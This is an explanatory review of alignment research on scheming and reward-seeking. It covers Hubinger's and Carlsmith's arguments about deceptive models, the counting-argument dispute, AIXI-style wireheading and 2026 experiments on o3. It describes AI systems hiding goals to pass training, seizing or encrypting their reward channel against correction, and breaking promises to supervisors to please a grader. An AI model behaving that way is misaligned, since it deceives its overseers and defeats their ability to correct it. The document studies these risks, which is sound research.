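Kirk also disputed the lengths themselves. The deceptive model has to refer to the trainers' objective whenever it plans in order to do well in training. A well-meaning model could use that same reference as its goal, so the two objectives might be about equally short. Most of the 450-bit difference in the invented example would then disappear. Hubinger would most likely reply, as he did in the other case, that a pointer has to identify the right thing in every situation, which is hard to specify. But the deceptive model must identify the right thing too, or it will fail the same tests.

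### Speed as a counterweight

A deceptive model has to go through a few extra steps to get from wanting gold coins in the long run to doing what the trainers want today, so a bias towards fast algorithms would count against it. Hubinger saw only a little hope in this, because he thought developers who imposed such a bias would get worse models. In the double descent experiments, the smallest language models that could fit their training data did worst on new data. He concluded that real-world regularities are simple rather than fast to compute, and predicted that models would move towards simplicity and away from speed as they got better at generalizing.

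The experiments only weakly support that conclusion. They varied network size, but a larger network has both more computation available and more weights to describe, so varying size doesn't separate the effects of speed and simplicity.

Hubinger described alignment as some number of bits "underwater", meaning that developers have to supply that much extra selection to get a model that isn't deceptive. Combining several models might be enough if the number is 10, but developers may have to redesign training altogether if it is 10,000. He didn't know which was closer. When a reader asked for probabilities, he gave some off the top of his head. He put the chance of eventually getting deceptive alignment at about 90% if developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, and about 70% if they kept scaling up language models in the style of GPT. The estimate for language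 models was lower because predicting the next word is a much simpler objective than winning human approval, so a deceptive model has less of an advantage in simplicity. He also gave a 60% chance of an existential catastrophe from deceptive alignment specifically, which Paul Christiano found "quite implausible".

### Hubinger's hope that networks differ from the ideal

Someone can reason this way about the shortest program without believing that neural networks are shortest programs. In September 2023, a participant in the discussion of Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) wrote that a simplicity prior seemed like good news for alignment. A commenter who appears to have been Hubinger disagreed, writing that essentially all his hope about the inductive biases of neural networks came from how they differ from an actual simplicity prior. He recommended the 2022 talk for the practical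 question about networks and Mark Xu's post on the malign Solomonoff prior for the theoretical question.

The two meant different things by "simple". The first participant meant functions that vary slowly, and would have been shocked if the bias of networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. So both doubted that networks follow the universal prior, but they disagreed about whether it would be good if networks did.

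Hubinger made a similar point in the comments on the talk. Brains and artificial networks both generalize well, so he thinks they must share a bias towards simplicity, but "pure simplicity bias doesn't actually get you alignment". His calculation under low path dependence is thus a warning about what a strong enough simplicity bias would do. It becomes a forecast only when combined with his view that today's networks already have much of this bias and that better ones will have more.

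### Carlsmith on paths and counts

Both writers took the word "schemer" from Ajeya Cotra. She had compared an AI developer to a child who inherits a company and must choose a manager from among saints, sycophants and schemers. Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that understands its training and aims to do well in training so that it, or other AIs, can gain power later.

Carlsmith compares schemers with three other kinds of model. If training rewards getting gold coins, one model may want gold coins, another may want anything made of gold, and a third may want the reward itself. All three care only about the current episode, roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes a model to perform. Carlsmith leaves out Hubinger's distinction between Christ models, which represent a goal directly, and Luther models, which point to it, because he couldn't see how the two differ. Hubinger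 told Carlsmith that he considers the Christ, or internally aligned, case unrealistic and includes it mainly because many people assume it.

Carlsmith was also wary of "path dependence", which he thought combined several questions. One is whether a different random start would lead to a different model. Another is whether building a model in small steps rules out designs that could be reached in one jump, as evolution seems to have had great trouble producing wheels. The differences between versions of BERT, which Hubinger used as evidence for high path dependence, bear on the first question. But two random samples can also differ, so this evidence is compatible with SGD behaving like random sampling and needn't conflict with his evidence for low path dependence. Carlsmith guessed that the path does matter, and he considered scheming more likely if it does. SGD might find a schemer's goal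 early and get stuck there, even if another kind of model would perform slightly better.

Carlsmith separates two arguments based on the number of possible schemers. The first, the strict counting argument, is that most models that get high reward are schemers, so SGD will probably select one. Carlsmith doesn't accept this step, because it treats every model as equally likely. Someone who prefers Mexican food may eat at a Mexican restaurant even if the town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Training can also overcome a very large imbalance. Suppose that there are 2^100 schemers' goals for every other goal that gets high reward. If each step of training can halve the number of goals that remain, 100 steps are enough to offset the imbalance, and a large training run has vastly more steps than that. This works only if training selects against schemers, and counting them doesn't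 show whether it does.

Carlsmith does accept what he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so without a strong reason to think that training won't select one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is informal and unprincipled, but he takes it more seriously than the other arguments that compare finished models. Belrose had already attacked Hubinger's reliance on counting, and a broader dispute followed in 2024. The hazy counting argument doesn't involve program length, so someone could accept it while believing that SGD has no bias towards simplicity.

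### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith complains that writers are often vague about what "simplicity" means. Hubinger measures it by the length of the code needed to rewrite a network's algorithm in a programming language. That length depends on the language, and Carlsmith isn't convinced that the differences between languages are too small to matter. He prefers to count the parameters that the network itself uses to encode the algorithm, which he calls parameter simplicity. A network has a limited number of parameters, so any not needed for one thing can help it earn reward elsewhere. He also warns that calling schemers simple just because there are many of them only restates the counting argument. In a footnote, he gives arguments from the malign Solomonoff prior little if any weight.

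He agrees that schemers probably have an advantage in simplicity, because SGD could give them any of a huge range of long-term goals, and some of those are bound to be simple. He roughly estimates the advantage for a model with a trillion parameters. Suppose the model uses at most 1% of them, or 10 billion, to represent at least 10,000 complex concepts such as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters on average, so a schemer that didn't have to represent honesty would save about a millionth of the model's parameters.

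But a schemer also has to represent honesty, because it has to know what its trainers reward. The only saving is in the extra parameters that turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Kirk had made the same objection without numbers. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may take longer to understand, but someone who understands both doesn't obviously need more machinery to pursue one than the other. Even if a model had 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label would be enough to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model.

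Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on how simplicity affects which model training produces. It is a negligible share of the model's capacity, but under the universal prior, a program 50 bits shorter gets 2^50 times the weight, or about a quadrillion. Carlsmith writes that simplicity could matter because it frees up resources that help the model earn reward, or because SGD favours simple models in addition to rewarding performance. His estimate is reassuring on the first view, which he finds more convincing. On the second, it would be reassuring only if the extra preference were mild.

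The Oxford experiments give some reason to think the preference for simplicity could be strong, since random weights favoured simple functions by many orders of magnitude. But those experiments measured the complexity of whole functions, so they don't show whether a 50-bit difference in the complexity of a goal would affect which goal SGD produces in a model with a trillion parameters. Carlsmith cites this research but says he hadn't looked into it in any depth.

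He also doubts that SGD searches for the shortest goal among all possible goals, because it might then produce a model with the goal of maximizing hydrogen even if its training had been entirely about gold coins, which he finds hard to believe. One could answer that goals connected to the training are simpler for the model to adopt, but then the trainers' objective and the reward itself should be among the simplest.

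### What scheming costs

A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to act. Carlsmith thinks working this out may be quite easy. Checking could be hard if the developers set traps, as it would be for someone planning a coup in a police state whose agents keep offering fake opportunities. A schemer that also sabotages its developers' work while they still control it has to cover its tracks and may lose reward.

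For a rough comparison, he imagines a network that can perform at most 10,000 sequential steps per input. A schemer that uses ten of them to decide to do well in training uses 0.1% of its computation on that decision. By his more generous estimate, a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters, a thousand times less. He concludes that the burden of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

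A percentage of computation and a percentage of parameters aren't in the same unit, though, and Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". The network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work. It might also store the conclusion and stop deriving it, which would use storage instead of time.

The formal priors give the opposite result. Under the speed prior that Filan and colleagues studied, taking 0.1% longer reduces a program's weight by only about 0.1%. If the schemer saved all 50 bits on its goal, it would still have about a quadrillion times its rival's weight. Carlsmith can rank speed above simplicity because he asks what helps a network earn reward. Someone who expects SGD to weight algorithms as a speed prior does would have to rank simplicity above speed, given the same ten steps and 50 bits.

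Carlsmith also considers whether a schemer would be worse at its job, as a man who stacks bricks for a future payment might be worse than one who loves the work. He finds this interesting but puts little weight on it. He suspects that the effects of speed and simplicity could both be too small to matter compared with accidents of training, such as when the developers stop. Speed would matter more if training pressed the model to use its resources as fully as possible. Developers could increase that pressure by giving the model less time or making it plan in writing that people can read.

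Overall, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, which he describes as "pulling a number from my gut". The estimate is for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has gone through ordinary training on long, varied real-world tasks. Goals that would lead to scheming seem alarmingly common to him, but scheming still seems to him a rather specific explanation of why any particular model does well in training.

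## AIXI's picture of reward and Alex Turner's objection

One of the types of model that Carlsmith compared with schemers seeks reward for its own sake. AIXI does this by definition, because its formula selects the action with the highest predicted total reward. Several writers expected capable AI trained by reinforcement learning to do the same. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that they had misunderstood what reward does to a neural network.

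### Why AIXI would seize its reward

For AIXI, reward is a number that arrives with each observation. People may send high numbers when it does useful work, but the formula only adds the numbers up. Suppose AIXI has 1,000 cycles left and can get a reward of 0.6 per cycle by working. It could instead spend 100 cycles taking control of the computer that sends the reward, receiving nothing during that time, and then get the maximum of 1 per cycle for the other 900. If it gives the takeover a 90% chance of success, and failure would bring no reward, its expected total is 810 from the takeover and 600 from working. AIXI therefore takes over, and then has a reason to stop people from undoing the change. Researchers call this kind of takeover wireheading, after experiments in which rats had an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre.

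Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, give the example of a program that maintains a computer system and earns reward for keeping it fast and secure. The program notices that a variable in the computer's memory matches its reward perfectly. It can raise its reward far beyond the normal range by changing the variable. It does so, then encrypts the whole system so that nobody can change the variable back.

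An agent that has to learn what its reward depends on has the same incentive. The maintenance program's experience fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the state of the system and the hypothesis that it depends on the number in memory. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealized agent in this position. They find that no observation can refute the second hypothesis, because every reward reaches the agent through the number, so the agent has an incentive to intervene in its own reward. They say the argument depends on a few assumptions, and they present it as an analysis of advanced agents that plan in an unknown environment.

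### From AIXI to reinforcement learning in general

Nick Bostrom made a broader claim in *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that if a reinforcement learner has a final goal at all, the goal is always to maximize future reward, and that reward consists of particular inputs from the environment. He therefore thought any such agent would probably wirehead if it understood the world well enough to think of doing so. In an article for the AI news site The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

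Everitt and Hutter were more cautious about neural networks. They expected intelligent agents to move closer to ideal Bayesian reasoning, because better reasoning helps an agent get what it wants. They also suggested that a network's possible settings loosely resemble a set of hypotheses, and that its tendency to favour some of them loosely resembles a prior. But they warned against taking the comparison too far, because networks don't update their beliefs perfectly. Even an agent that did could want almost anything, since Bayes' rule governs only what an agent believes. AIXI seeks reward because Hutter wrote reward into its formula.

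The examples that Everitt and Hutter collected for agents with a fixed reward function show how little evidence there was in 2018 of AI systems tampering with their reward signals. Their real cases of tampering involved rats and people with electrodes in their brains. In their real cases involving AI, the scoring system rewarded the wrong behavior. For example, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners earned more points by circling and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race, without tampering with the scoring system.

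As one remedy for tampering, Everitt and Hutter proposed an agent that imagines possible futures and scores them with its present reward function. If the maintenance program imagined a future with a large number in memory but a slow, encrypted system, its present reward function would give that future a low score. The program could still gain by faking its observations. The remedy probably requires an agent with a separate model of the world. Everitt and Hutter saw no way to apply it to "model-free" agents, which learn only how much reward to expect from each available action.

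### What reward does in policy-gradient training

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), the argument starts from the calculation that training performs. Turner later specified that he meant policy-gradient methods. These include PPO, which developers have used widely to train language models, and REINFORCE, a simpler method from 1992. The network gives each possible action a probability, the training program picks an action at random according to those probabilities, and the reward determines how far the weights move. In its simplest form, the rule is:

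change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of log(probability of the action taken)

Suppose that a robot's network has a single weight w and puts a piece of trash in the bin with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The weight starts at 0, so the probability is 50%. The robot puts the trash away and its trainer gives it a reward of 1. The gradient of the log probability is one minus the probability, or 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, w rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability rises to about 56%. A reward of 2 would have raised w by 0.5 and the probability to about 62%. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing. The reward scales the update, but the network doesn't need to represent the reward or even receive it as an input.

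Now suppose the room contains a button that would give a reward of 1,000, but the robot never presses it during training. The 1,000 never enters the calculation, so it doesn't affect the weights. AIXI would take the reward into account as soon as any program that fits its experience predicted it.

Turner concludes that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. If the robot was tracking trash and bins, it will do more of that. When it later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it. It might even foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead of the trash, so less trash would end up in the bin. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons.

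Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. He grants that AIXI is one, and says it "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. But he knows of no reason to think that real systems trained by reinforcement learning become more like AIXI as they improve. He also rejects the argument that training must produce reward optimizers because it selects for reward. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it in training, as with the agent trained on red doors.

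A co-author of "Risks from Learned Optimization" replied that the paper already contained this point, since it distinguishes a network's objective from the one used in training. Turner answered that the paper still calls the reward function an objective, which he considers misleading. The two agreed about the mechanism, and much of their dispute was about terminology.

Turner's argument doesn't rule out reward optimizers. If a network already chooses actions by thinking about reward, a high reward will strengthen that thinking too. He said he knew of no detailed account of how such thinking would come to dominate a network's decisions, and asked for one.

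### Search at run time and learned responses

The AI researcher Beren Millidge explained more generally how AIXI differs from most trained networks by distinguishing direct from amortized optimization. A direct optimizer searches for a good answer each time it faces a problem, as navigation software does when it compares routes. An amortized optimizer has learned from many earlier problems to go straight from a situation to a response, like a taxi driver who turns left out of habit. AIXI is entirely direct, whereas a network trained by policy gradients can score well because training has shaped its responses, without ever searching for actions that bring reward.

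Some systems combine the two. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, searches possible continuations, guided by networks that suggest moves and evaluate positions. In later versions, the networks also learn from the results of the search, which improves the next search. Millidge expects AI to develop in this direction and sees most of the danger there. Turner replied that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, still plays extremely well without search, and that direct optimization had not worked at scale. He would call a system reward-driven if most of its optimization came from search.

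Wireheading also requires a planner whose model of the world includes its own reward channel. AlphaGo searches for wins inside a model of the game that doesn't include the computer that records who won, so it can't find a plan to falsify the result, however much it searches.

Another critic said the claim Turner attacked was about different algorithms from the ones Turner discussed. Bostrom described systems that gradually build an evaluation function, as a backgammon program does when it learns how promising each position is. Such a system has a part that predicts future reward, and some systems also learn a model of the world and plan or practise inside it. A defender of Turner replied that policy-gradient methods were more than twenty years old when Bostrom's book appeared, and that many algorithms use reward to scale updates. The critic is right that Turner's argument doesn't cover every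 method Bostrom had in mind. Still, a learned evaluation function leads to wireheading only if it gives tampering a high value, which the system would have to infer without having experienced tampering.

Policy-gradient training can also produce a network that behaves like a direct optimizer. Suppose a network repeatedly plays a game with two levers. One lever gives a reward half the time until, at some point, it stops working and the other lever starts. A working lever fails five times in a row only one time in 32, while a dead lever always does. A network trained on many such games may learn to switch after about five failures, as it should by a Bayesian calculation if levers rarely stop working. One of Turner's critics argued that such a network has learned an algorithm whose target is reward, even though the training method contains no concept of reward as a goal. "Risks from Learned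 Optimization" raised the parallel possibility that training could produce a network that itself performs search.

Some researchers still regard AIXI as a good abstraction of many reinforcement learning algorithms. One pointed to theorems showing that these algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward, and argued that nobody would use them if they didn't work roughly that way in practice. Turner answered that the theorems require the agent to try everything repeatedly. A robot that did so would soon destroy itself, and a language model will never try every string of text. The theorems therefore don't show that a trained agent will find a rare action such as seizing its reward channel, although they help explain why training works on common actions.

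### Whether training would favour pursuing reward

Paul Christiano offered an argument for expecting reward-seeking that doesn't depend on AIXI. If a network understands the world well, it will tend to score higher by choosing whatever it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to select the reward-seeking policy over time.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a reinforcement learning system, replied that the order of events could prevent this. Reward and task completion may go together in the early examples, so the agent may come to want the task done. If it later becomes able to foresee how training would change it, it can avoid situations in which pursuing reward would bring more of it than doing the task. Christiano thought this would work only if reward matched task completion perfectly. Lukas Finnveden similarly pointed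 out that an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the raters will like. Small differences between reward and task occur in nearly every example, so an agent can't avoid them the way it can easily avoid one dangerous button.

Another critic of Turner argued that an inductive bias towards simplicity would favour reward as a goal, because "make these particular input bits high" is simpler than human preferences. This argument relies on the idealized-inductor picture, and it has the weakness that Carlsmith found in simplicity arguments about schemers, since a capable network may already represent both concepts. The critic also made the sounder point that, even if Turner were right, an agent that doesn't want reward could still want something else that people would regret, so refuting the wireheading argument doesn't show that reinforcement learning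 is safe.

### Evidence from trained language models

In 2022 Turner noted that he hadn't analysed what happens when a language model learns from human text first and from reward afterwards. By 2025 he accepted that this order of training weakened one of his arguments. He had assumed that an agent wouldn't think about reward early in training, so training couldn't strengthen such thoughts. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins.

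Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya found that thoughts of this kind became more common as OpenAI trained its model o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published on OpenAI's alignment research blog, they studied versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. In later versions, the model's written reasoning more often mentioned how someone might grade or monitor it, even in tests where the reasoning did not get longer. The model also searched more often for a program that might be grading it. In one test, it wrote that it had to decide what to answer "to maximize final reward".

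Turner had cautioned that such remarks are ambiguous. A model may write "reward" as shorthand for doing well, imitate stories about AI, or want reward as a means to another goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader change what it does. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies adopt the style they believe the grader likes, the model is putting the grader's preference above the users'. The documents had to cover users' preferences too, because a model that read only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing.

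Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, though a model trained to please users often appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. They then applied it to four versions of o3 from the same capabilities training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little.

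The tendency also affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, but found none that accounted for the results.

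These results are strong evidence against the expectation that training would teach models to care only about their tasks. In these tests, the late model's choices depended heavily on what it believed would earn a high score, as Christiano's argument implies. The results support the analogy with AIXI less, because AIXI pursues reward from its first step, while the tendency in o3 grew gradually. That gradual growth fits Turner's account, in which reward strengthens thoughts that a model already has.

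Some trained networks also represent their graders internally. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor its written reasoning had mentioned one. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the corresponding representation in Claude Fable 5, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Turner is still right that the mathematics of the update does not require a network to represent reward, but his claim describes these models poorly.

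It is less clear how far this carries over to ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. By the time OpenAI released o3, such reasoning had fallen from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test about falsifying records, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in a test with an impossible coding task. In the first test, graders may have stopped influencing the model, or it may have only stopped writing about them. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) also reports that o3 increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions during capabilities training, and that the released version did so less. Released models still show the tendency, however. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b sided with the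 grader in a test of coding style by an average of 33 percentage points, which rose to 86 after other researchers trained it to cheat on tests.

Some bad behaviour in everyday use may come from habit rather than the pursuit of reward. One critic of the reward-seeking explanation observed that models keep overstating their success even when a user makes clear that they don't want this. An agent trying to please its judge would adapt. The critic accepted that models do adapt to their beliefs about graders in some tests, so one model may have both the habits and a more flexible strategy of adapting to graders. In Millidge's terms, the habits are amortized, and the strategy involves at least some reasoning at run time.

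None of these experiments tests AIXI's most distinctive behaviour, seizing the reward channel. In the promise test, the model broke its word to finish its task, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward. Turner pointed to an earlier experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and Claude rewrote it in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a model would have to choose reward without a completed task more than 70% of the time, across varied situations, and try to influence the reward signal itself.

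## The 2024 dispute over counting arguments

Joe Carlsmith had rejected the strict counting argument for scheming, which goes straight from "most models that get high reward are schemers" to "training will probably produce a schemer", but he took a looser version seriously. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope thought both versions fail for the same reason. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, published on the blog AI Optimists in February 2024, they put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1% or less, compared with Carlsmith's estimate of about 25%.

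Evan Hubinger replied that "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" had refuted an argument he never made. Much of the dispute that followed was about whether a counting argument should count functions, programs or settings of a network's weights.

### Why networks ought to overfit

A network overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Belrose and Pope point out that a network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, while an overfitting network can give almost any output on them. There are far more ways to overfit, so by the reasoning of the strict counting argument, SGD should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

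Belrose and Pope use the example of an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which makes about 10^430,100,828 possible mappings from pairs to answers. Writing down one mapping would take about 179 megabytes. The network trained on 992 problems. About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 mappings fit all of those, and one picked at random would give the right answer to about one new problem in 19,999. The share of them that would give the right answer to more than half of the new problems is so small that the software Belrose and Pope used rounded it to zero. The trained network nevertheless learned to solve problems it hadn't seen.

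Counting arguments also imply that larger networks will do worse on new data, because they can express more functions. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually do better and never do worse, as long as engineers adjust the starting weights and step sizes for the width.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. They added a term to the loss that rewarded bad performance on a set of held-out examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary SGD found a network that fit the training data perfectly and scored 98.5% on new examples, although many poisoned networks lay close to it in parameter space. SGD therefore avoids bad solutions unless the loss rewards them, but the experiment doesn't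 show how much of parameter space those solutions take up.

This refutes the strict argument. It is less damaging to Carlsmith's looser version, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer are only a reason to take the possibility seriously until there is evidence about what training selects. Belrose and Pope answer that someone could have said the same about overfitting, and would have been wrong. But before seeing a trained network, someone might reasonably have worried about overfitting, and it took experiments to show that it was mostly not a problem. Researchers don't have a comparable record of experiments on whether capable, goal-directed models scheme.

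### Indifference about behavior and about goals

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favor any of them. They say it works for dice only because people make dice that land on each side equally often. It gives the wrong answer for the angle at which a die comes to rest, because dice almost never balance on a corner. It also makes every event 50% likely if the outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't".

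Carlsmith replied that his critics hadn't offered another way to reason under ignorance. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, most of us would start by giving any particular resident about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to make that estimate correct. Whatever justifies that estimate might also justify taking schemers seriously. The challenge is fair, but in a town we can count people, while possible AI systems have no obvious unit to count.

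Belrose and Pope also consider how someone could accept the evidence on overfitting and still use a counting argument about goals. The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to the things that explain everything else. Suppose a model has a "goal slot" whose contents direct an all-purpose planning engine. Its goal would then explain its behavior, so under Huemer's rule, one could count goals but not behaviors.

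They deny that networks are likely to have such a slot. In their view, a network learns many rules of thumb that different contexts trigger, and people may describe the resulting behavior as pursuing a goal. They cite Beren Millidge's point that keeping planning completely separate from goals is inefficient, because the system has to store information it would need only if it had a different goal.

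Even an explicit internal objective might not be the kind of goal that leads to scheming. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes plans, a classifier estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the number of proposals were enormous, they would expect the winning plan to exploit quirks of the classifier, perhaps by having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, but not to blackmail the administrators. The example shows that searching for the best score needn't lead to scheming. But their planner isn't trained on the results of its plans, whereas Carlsmith's estimate was for models trained on long real-world tasks, where reward depends on results.

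The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought Belrose and Pope had correctly refuted a mediocre but common version of the counting argument. He was less impressed by what they wrote about goals. He argued that training a network as a whole doesn't rule out separate parts, because evolution also shapes whole organisms at once, and organisms are still highly modular.

Others disputed the claim that SGD only has to produce systems that behave well in situations they are likely to encounter. One reader cited fertility rates of 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China as evidence of what can happen when the environment changes. Belrose answered that evolution had no need to prepare people for the modern world, and that deployed AI faces fairly mild changes and gets frequent retraining. Her critics expected future AI agents to have a real opportunity to seize power at some point,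 a situation that training can't safely include.

### Hubinger's count of programs

Hubinger agrees that counting functions is a mistake, but for a different reason. In an exercise he set for readers, someone considers data points on a straight line and argues that there is only one way to implement the line, while a program that memorizes the points can do anything everywhere else, so memorizing programs must have more total weight. Belrose and Pope would object to treating a larger number as a higher probability, whereas Hubinger objects to the claim that there is only one way to implement the line. Anyone can add comments, or other text that the machine ignores, to a program, and each version is another way to implement the same line.

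His own count uses the tape of a universal machine, where each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Solomonoff's weights arise in the same way. Suppose that a program for the line needs 100 bits, and that a memorizing program needs 200 bits to store the points and has another 50 bits that can take any values and determine its output at new points.

| | Line | Memorized points |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed to fit the data | 100 | 200 |
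| Free bits that affect new points | 0 | 50 |
| Number of different programs | 1 | 2^50 |
| Weight of each program | 2^(−100) | 2^(−250) |
| Total weight | 2^(−100) | 2^(−200) |

Each free bit doubles the number of memorizing programs and halves the weight of each one, so their total weight stays the same. Only the bits needed to fit the data affect the comparison, and the line outweighs the memorizing programs by 2^100 to 1. The program for the line needs no free bits, and the rest of its tape can contain anything, so far more tapes begin with it than with the memorizing programs. Counting tapes is therefore equivalent to preferring short programs.

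The same calculation gives the right answer for addition. Storing 992 sums takes about 14,200 bits, while a program that adds might need a few hundred, so the program that adds has vastly more weight. A program could also add correctly except on one new problem. Specifying that problem takes about 27 bits and specifying a wrong answer takes 14, but there are about 2^41 such programs. Their number offsets those 41 bits, so only the length of the instruction to make an exception reduces their combined weight. If that instruction takes 20 bits, all these programs together have about a millionth of the weight of the correct one.

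Another of Belrose and Pope's parallels fails for the same reason. They suggested that an overfitting network could be simpler than one that generalizes, because it could give the same answer to every input outside the training data. But it would still have to store the 992 answers.

Hubinger then applied the count to goals, assuming as in his 2022 talk that a deceptive model and an aligned one differ only in their objectives. The aligned objective takes *a* bits to specify. A particular long-term goal takes *l* + *b* bits, where the first *l* bits make it a long-term goal and the other *b* bits specify which one. Any setting of those *b* bits works for deception. If *a* is 60, *l* is 40 and *b* is 30, the aligned objective has weight 2^(−60) and each deceptive one has weight 2^(−70). But there are 2^30 deceptive objectives, so their total weight is 2^(−40), about a million times that of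 the aligned objective.

So even when the simplest aligned objective is shorter than any deceptive one, deceptive objectives can still be more likely in total. Carlsmith had noted that writers sometimes present the strict counting argument as an argument about simplicity, and Hubinger's calculation shows why the two are hard to separate. It also led him to think that deception is likely because networks don't overfit, since a deceptive strategy could be a short rule that accounts for a lot of training data. He would worry much less about models that only memorized their data.

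The calculation is correct, but its conclusion depends on l being smaller than a, which Hubinger assumes without trying to measure either number. One commenter pointed out that he had also allowed only one objective that performs well without deception, whereas a model might pursue any of many objectives that closely track reward. With about a million such objectives of 60 bits each, the two sides would be equal. Some of those objectives might be imperfect but safe in practice, for example because the model cares only about its current task. Hubinger accepted the point and said he had chosen the simplest version to show that counting can be consistent with generalization.

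### From programs to parameters

Belrose denied that Hubinger's method is a kind of indifference, because it gives short programs exponentially more weight. Hubinger answered that he assumes only a fair coin flip for each bit, and that the weights follow from this. But the weights also depend on which machine reads the tape, and a different machine could change the relative lengths of the programs for two goals by more than the 20 bits that determined the result in the example above.

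Her main objection was that neural networks aren't Turing machines. Training searches the parameters of "an arithmetic circuit of fixed structure, size, and runtime", she wrote, so Solomonoff induction, speed priors and circuit priors are all "inapplicable". She granted that the Solomonoff prior might be malign in Paul Christiano's sense and could lead to scheming, but she took that as a reason not to model machine learning with it.

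Hubinger said that his criticism did not depend on Solomonoff induction in particular. He was using it to check the argument's logic, which he could do without endorsing the premises. He also said it was trivial to restrict the count to algorithms of a fixed size, and Belrose asked him to show how.

A reader's example shows how the counting argument can apply to a network of fixed size. Suppose a network can store any file of exactly one megabyte. A table of the training data fills half the file and leaves 4 million bits free, so 2^4,000,000 different files contain the table. An algorithm that fills one kilobyte leaves 7,992,000 bits free for meaningless comments, so 2^7,992,000 files contain it. In a neural network, weights that don't affect the outputs could serve the same purpose as the comments. But which functions leave the most weights free depends on the network's architecture, and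 a goal that is short in Python may not be one of them.

Alex Turner made this the central issue in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, published in March 2024. It began as a retreat memo inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. The draft said that counting arguments fail because they count functions, and Turner kept that diagnosis. He argues that a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. It would also have to account for the network's symmetries, since swapping two units along with all their connections changes the parameters but not the function. He thinks the existing counting arguments provide approximately no evidence, and he includes among the irrelevant ones two of his own papers, which argue that certain kinds of decision-makers tend to seek power.

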